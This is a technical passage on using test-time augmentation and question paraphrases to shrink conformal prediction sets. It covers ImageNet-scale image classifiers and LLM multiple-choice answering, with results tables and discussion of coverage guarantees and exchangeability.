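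Shanmugam and colleagues replaced the model's probabilities with a weighted combination of its probabilities on augmented views. As in their earlier work on accuracy, they learned one weight per alteration. They fitted the weights on 20% of the labelled images by minimising the negative log-likelihood, and used the other 80% to find the threshold.

Using separate images to learn the weights and to set the threshold preserves the coverage guarantee. Once the weights are fixed, the network and its views act as one classifier that was fitted to neither the threshold images nor the new image, so their scores remain exchangeable. If the same images were used for both steps, the weights would fit those images too closely. Their scores would then be lower than those of new images, the threshold would be too low, and the sets would miss the true class too often. *Effect of Data Augmentation on Conformal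 Prediction for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) notes that augmentation can also void the guarantee if it breaks exchangeability.

The user must also treat the threshold images and the new images alike. In the draft, augmenting only the threshold images made the sets smaller but broke the guarantee. Augmenting only the new images kept coverage, the share of sets that contain the true class, but made the sets much larger. Averaging spreads probability over more classes, so more of them fit under a threshold that came from sharper predictions.

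### How much smaller the sets became

The experiments used ImageNet, iNaturalist (100,000 photographs of 10,000 species) and CUB-Birds (5,794 photographs of 200 kinds of bird). The main network, ResNet-50, was 76% to 81% accurate on the three datasets. Half of the images were used to set the weights and the threshold, and the other half were used for testing, with ten random splits. One group of views consisted of a flip and a slight crop. A larger group had twelve alterations, including blur, rotation and inverted colours. The table gives the average number of classes per set with RAPS.

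| Guarantee and data | Clean input | Flip and crop, plain average | Twelve alterations, plain average | Twelve alterations, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, ImageNet | 37.8 | 31.7 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| 99%, iNaturalist | 61.4 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| 99%, CUB-Birds | 15.3 | 14.6 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| 95%, ImageNet | 5.64 | 4.91 | 5.32 | 4.89 |
| 95%, iNaturalist | 7.99 | 6.45 | 7.07 | 6.68 |
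| 95%, CUB-Birds | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.57 |

Learned weights over the twelve alterations made the sets about 10% smaller on average, and coverage stayed at or slightly above its target. The weights mattered most for this larger group, where they consistently gave blur, shear and reduced sharpness a weight of zero. But a plain average over the flip and the crop did about as well on ImageNet and iNaturalist. It needs three model runs instead of thirteen, counting the clean input, and leaves all the labelled images for setting the threshold.

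Shanmugam and colleagues also report that ResNet-50 with augmentation produced smaller sets than the deeper ResNet-101 without it. This is true at a 99% guarantee (31.2 classes against 33.6), but at 95% ResNet-101 was slightly ahead (4.79 against 4.89), and at 90% the two nearly tied. ResNet-101 takes only about twice the computation of ResNet-50, so a user who can choose between them can get sets of about this size with less computation by running ResNet-101 once than by using ResNet-50 with augmentation.

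Under distribution shift, augmentation made the prediction sets 14% smaller on average. The test images had one of four types of corruption, while the weights and the threshold came from ordinary photographs. Augmentation never lowered coverage compared with the unaugmented input, and it sometimes raised it. However, coverage fell short of the target with and without augmentation, because corrupted images are not exchangeable with ordinary ones.

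### Gains below the top class

Correcting wrong predictions explains little of the improvement. Learned weights raised ImageNet accuracy only from 76.1% to 77.1%, and only 3% of the sets that shrank belonged to images whose top prediction became correct. Augmentation mostly helped by raising true classes that the network had ranked low, for example from 200th place to 100th. This lowers the conformal scores of those images, which lowers the threshold.

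ECE on the predicted class does not reflect changes in the probabilities of the other classes. Suppose the clean photograph of a malamute gives "wolf" 0.60 and "malamute" 0.01, in ninth place, and the average over views gives "wolf" 0.60 and "malamute" 0.06, in third place. Both count toward ECE as a wrong prediction at a confidence of 0.60, but the negative log-likelihood falls from 4.6 to 2.8. Temperature scaling could not have raised the rank of "malamute", because it preserves the order of the classes.

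Averaging usually lowers the top probability as well, and Shanmugam and colleagues think this is why APS gained more than RAPS. APS is sensitive to noise in very small probabilities, which averaging smooths out. At a 99% guarantee, learned weights over the twelve alterations cut APS's ImageNet sets from 98.5 classes to 69.0. The APS results are less reliable, though, because at a 95% guarantee its sets on clean ImageNet photographs contained the true class only 93.1% of the time, a shortfall too large to be chance with at least 20,000 labelled images.

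A user can check in advance, on labelled images, whether augmentation is worthwhile. The check is to find the smallest $k$ for which the $k$ most probable classes include the true class often enough, once with augmentation and once without. Augmentation lowered $k$ on ImageNet and iNaturalist but not on CUB-Birds.

### Uneven gains

Test-time augmentation shrank prediction sets most for the classes that started with the largest ones. At a 99% guarantee on ImageNet, the correlation between a class's average set size and its reduction was 0.89, partly because small sets have less room to shrink. Sets also shrank more for classes that the network often got wrong, but that correlation was weaker, at 0.55.

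On CUB-Birds, learned weights barely reduced set size at a 95% guarantee, and the sets grew for most classes. Shanmugam and colleagues suspect that the 2,827 labelled images were too few, against 25,000 for ImageNet. The plain average did reduce the sets, which supports this explanation because it has no weights to fit. But the small gain on CUB-Birds faded as the number of labelled images grew, which a shortage of data would not explain. With APS, flip and crop augmentation enlarged the iNaturalist sets at every guarantee level, for example from 33.5 to 36.9 classes at 95% with learned weights. It also enlarged the CUB-Birds sets at 95% and 90%, by less than half a class.

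The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so the sets can fail much more often for some groups. Shanmugam and colleagues grouped the images by the size of their sets and measured the largest gap between any group's coverage and the target. On ImageNet, augmentation with learned weights widened this gap from 0.21 to 0.33 at a 95% guarantee and from 0.13 to 0.32 at 90%. These gaps must be shortfalls, because coverage can exceed a 90% target by at most 0.10. With augmentation, the sets for the worst group, which may hold few images, contained the true class only about 60% of the time. They call the increase statistically insignificant, but it is several times the standard error implied by the spread over ten splits, so the smaller sets may have made coverage less even.

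### Paraphrases of a question

A multiple-choice question also has a fixed list of possible answers, so the same approach works for language models. Xin, Qiang and colleagues applied it in October 2026, in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, with a 90% guarantee. They took 10,000 questions from each of seven collections, two of them medical, and gave every question six options by adding "I don't know" and "None of the above". The method has three steps:

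1. A language model, Qwen3-8B, writes six paraphrases of the question.
2. A small separate network reads the language model's internal state for each paraphrase and gives every option a probability. Its 4,000 labelled training questions are different from those that set the threshold.
3. The score of an option is one minus its average probability over the six paraphrases. The threshold follows as before.

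The guarantee holds without further assumptions if the threshold questions and the new questions are either all in their original wording or all reworded in the same way. It becomes harder to keep when the threshold comes from original questions and people later ask theirs in other words. For that case the proof assumes distributional closedness. If $\mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of paraphrases of a question $x$, the assumption is that

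$$\mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid x') = \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid x)$$

for almost every paraphrase $x'$ of $x$. Rewording a reworded question must therefore give the same range of questions as rewording the original. Drift in meaning violates this. "Which organ makes insulin?" might become "Where does insulin come from?", and a paraphrase of that could ask which companies manufacture it.

If the two distributions differ by $\varepsilon$ on average (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event), coverage can shift by up to $m\varepsilon$ with $m$ paraphrases. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and six paraphrases, it can shift by up to 12 percentage points. Xin and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that their paraphrases meet the assumption. When the threshold was set on original questions, coverage on reworded ones was 85.5% for general knowledge and 87.6% for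 dialogue, but 93.1% for summaries.

The complete method often produced prediction sets half the size of those built from the language model's own probabilities, but the paraphrases contributed little to this reduction. The table gives averages over five collections, using original questions to set the threshold and reworded ones for the test.

| Source of the probabilities | Versions of each question | Coverage | Average set size |
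|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 | 91.4% | 2.89 |
| Language model | 6 | 86.1% | 2.04 |
| Small network | 1 | 90.0% | 1.36 |
| Small network | 6 | 89.8% | 1.33 |

The small network accounts for nearly all of the reduction. With it, averaging over six paraphrases made the sets only 2% smaller, though it also made them steadier, as the number of options that entered or left a set after a rewording fell from 0.20 to 0.17 per question. Sets built by averaging the language model's own probabilities were smaller only because they missed the 90% target. When all questions kept their original wording, these sets met the target but were larger on four of the five collections, growing from 2.17 to 2.48 options for general knowledge, for example.

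Generating six paraphrases made each answer 23 to 83 times slower than a single run. A user of a closed service also cannot build the small network, and so could use only the averaging method that did worst here.

How the user combines the paraphrases can also matter. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) builds sets from 30 paraphrased prompts and favours classes that rank high under all of them. For one small vision-language model, these sets were 1.4% smaller than those from a plain average, and 5.8% smaller with only the 20 best paraphrases.
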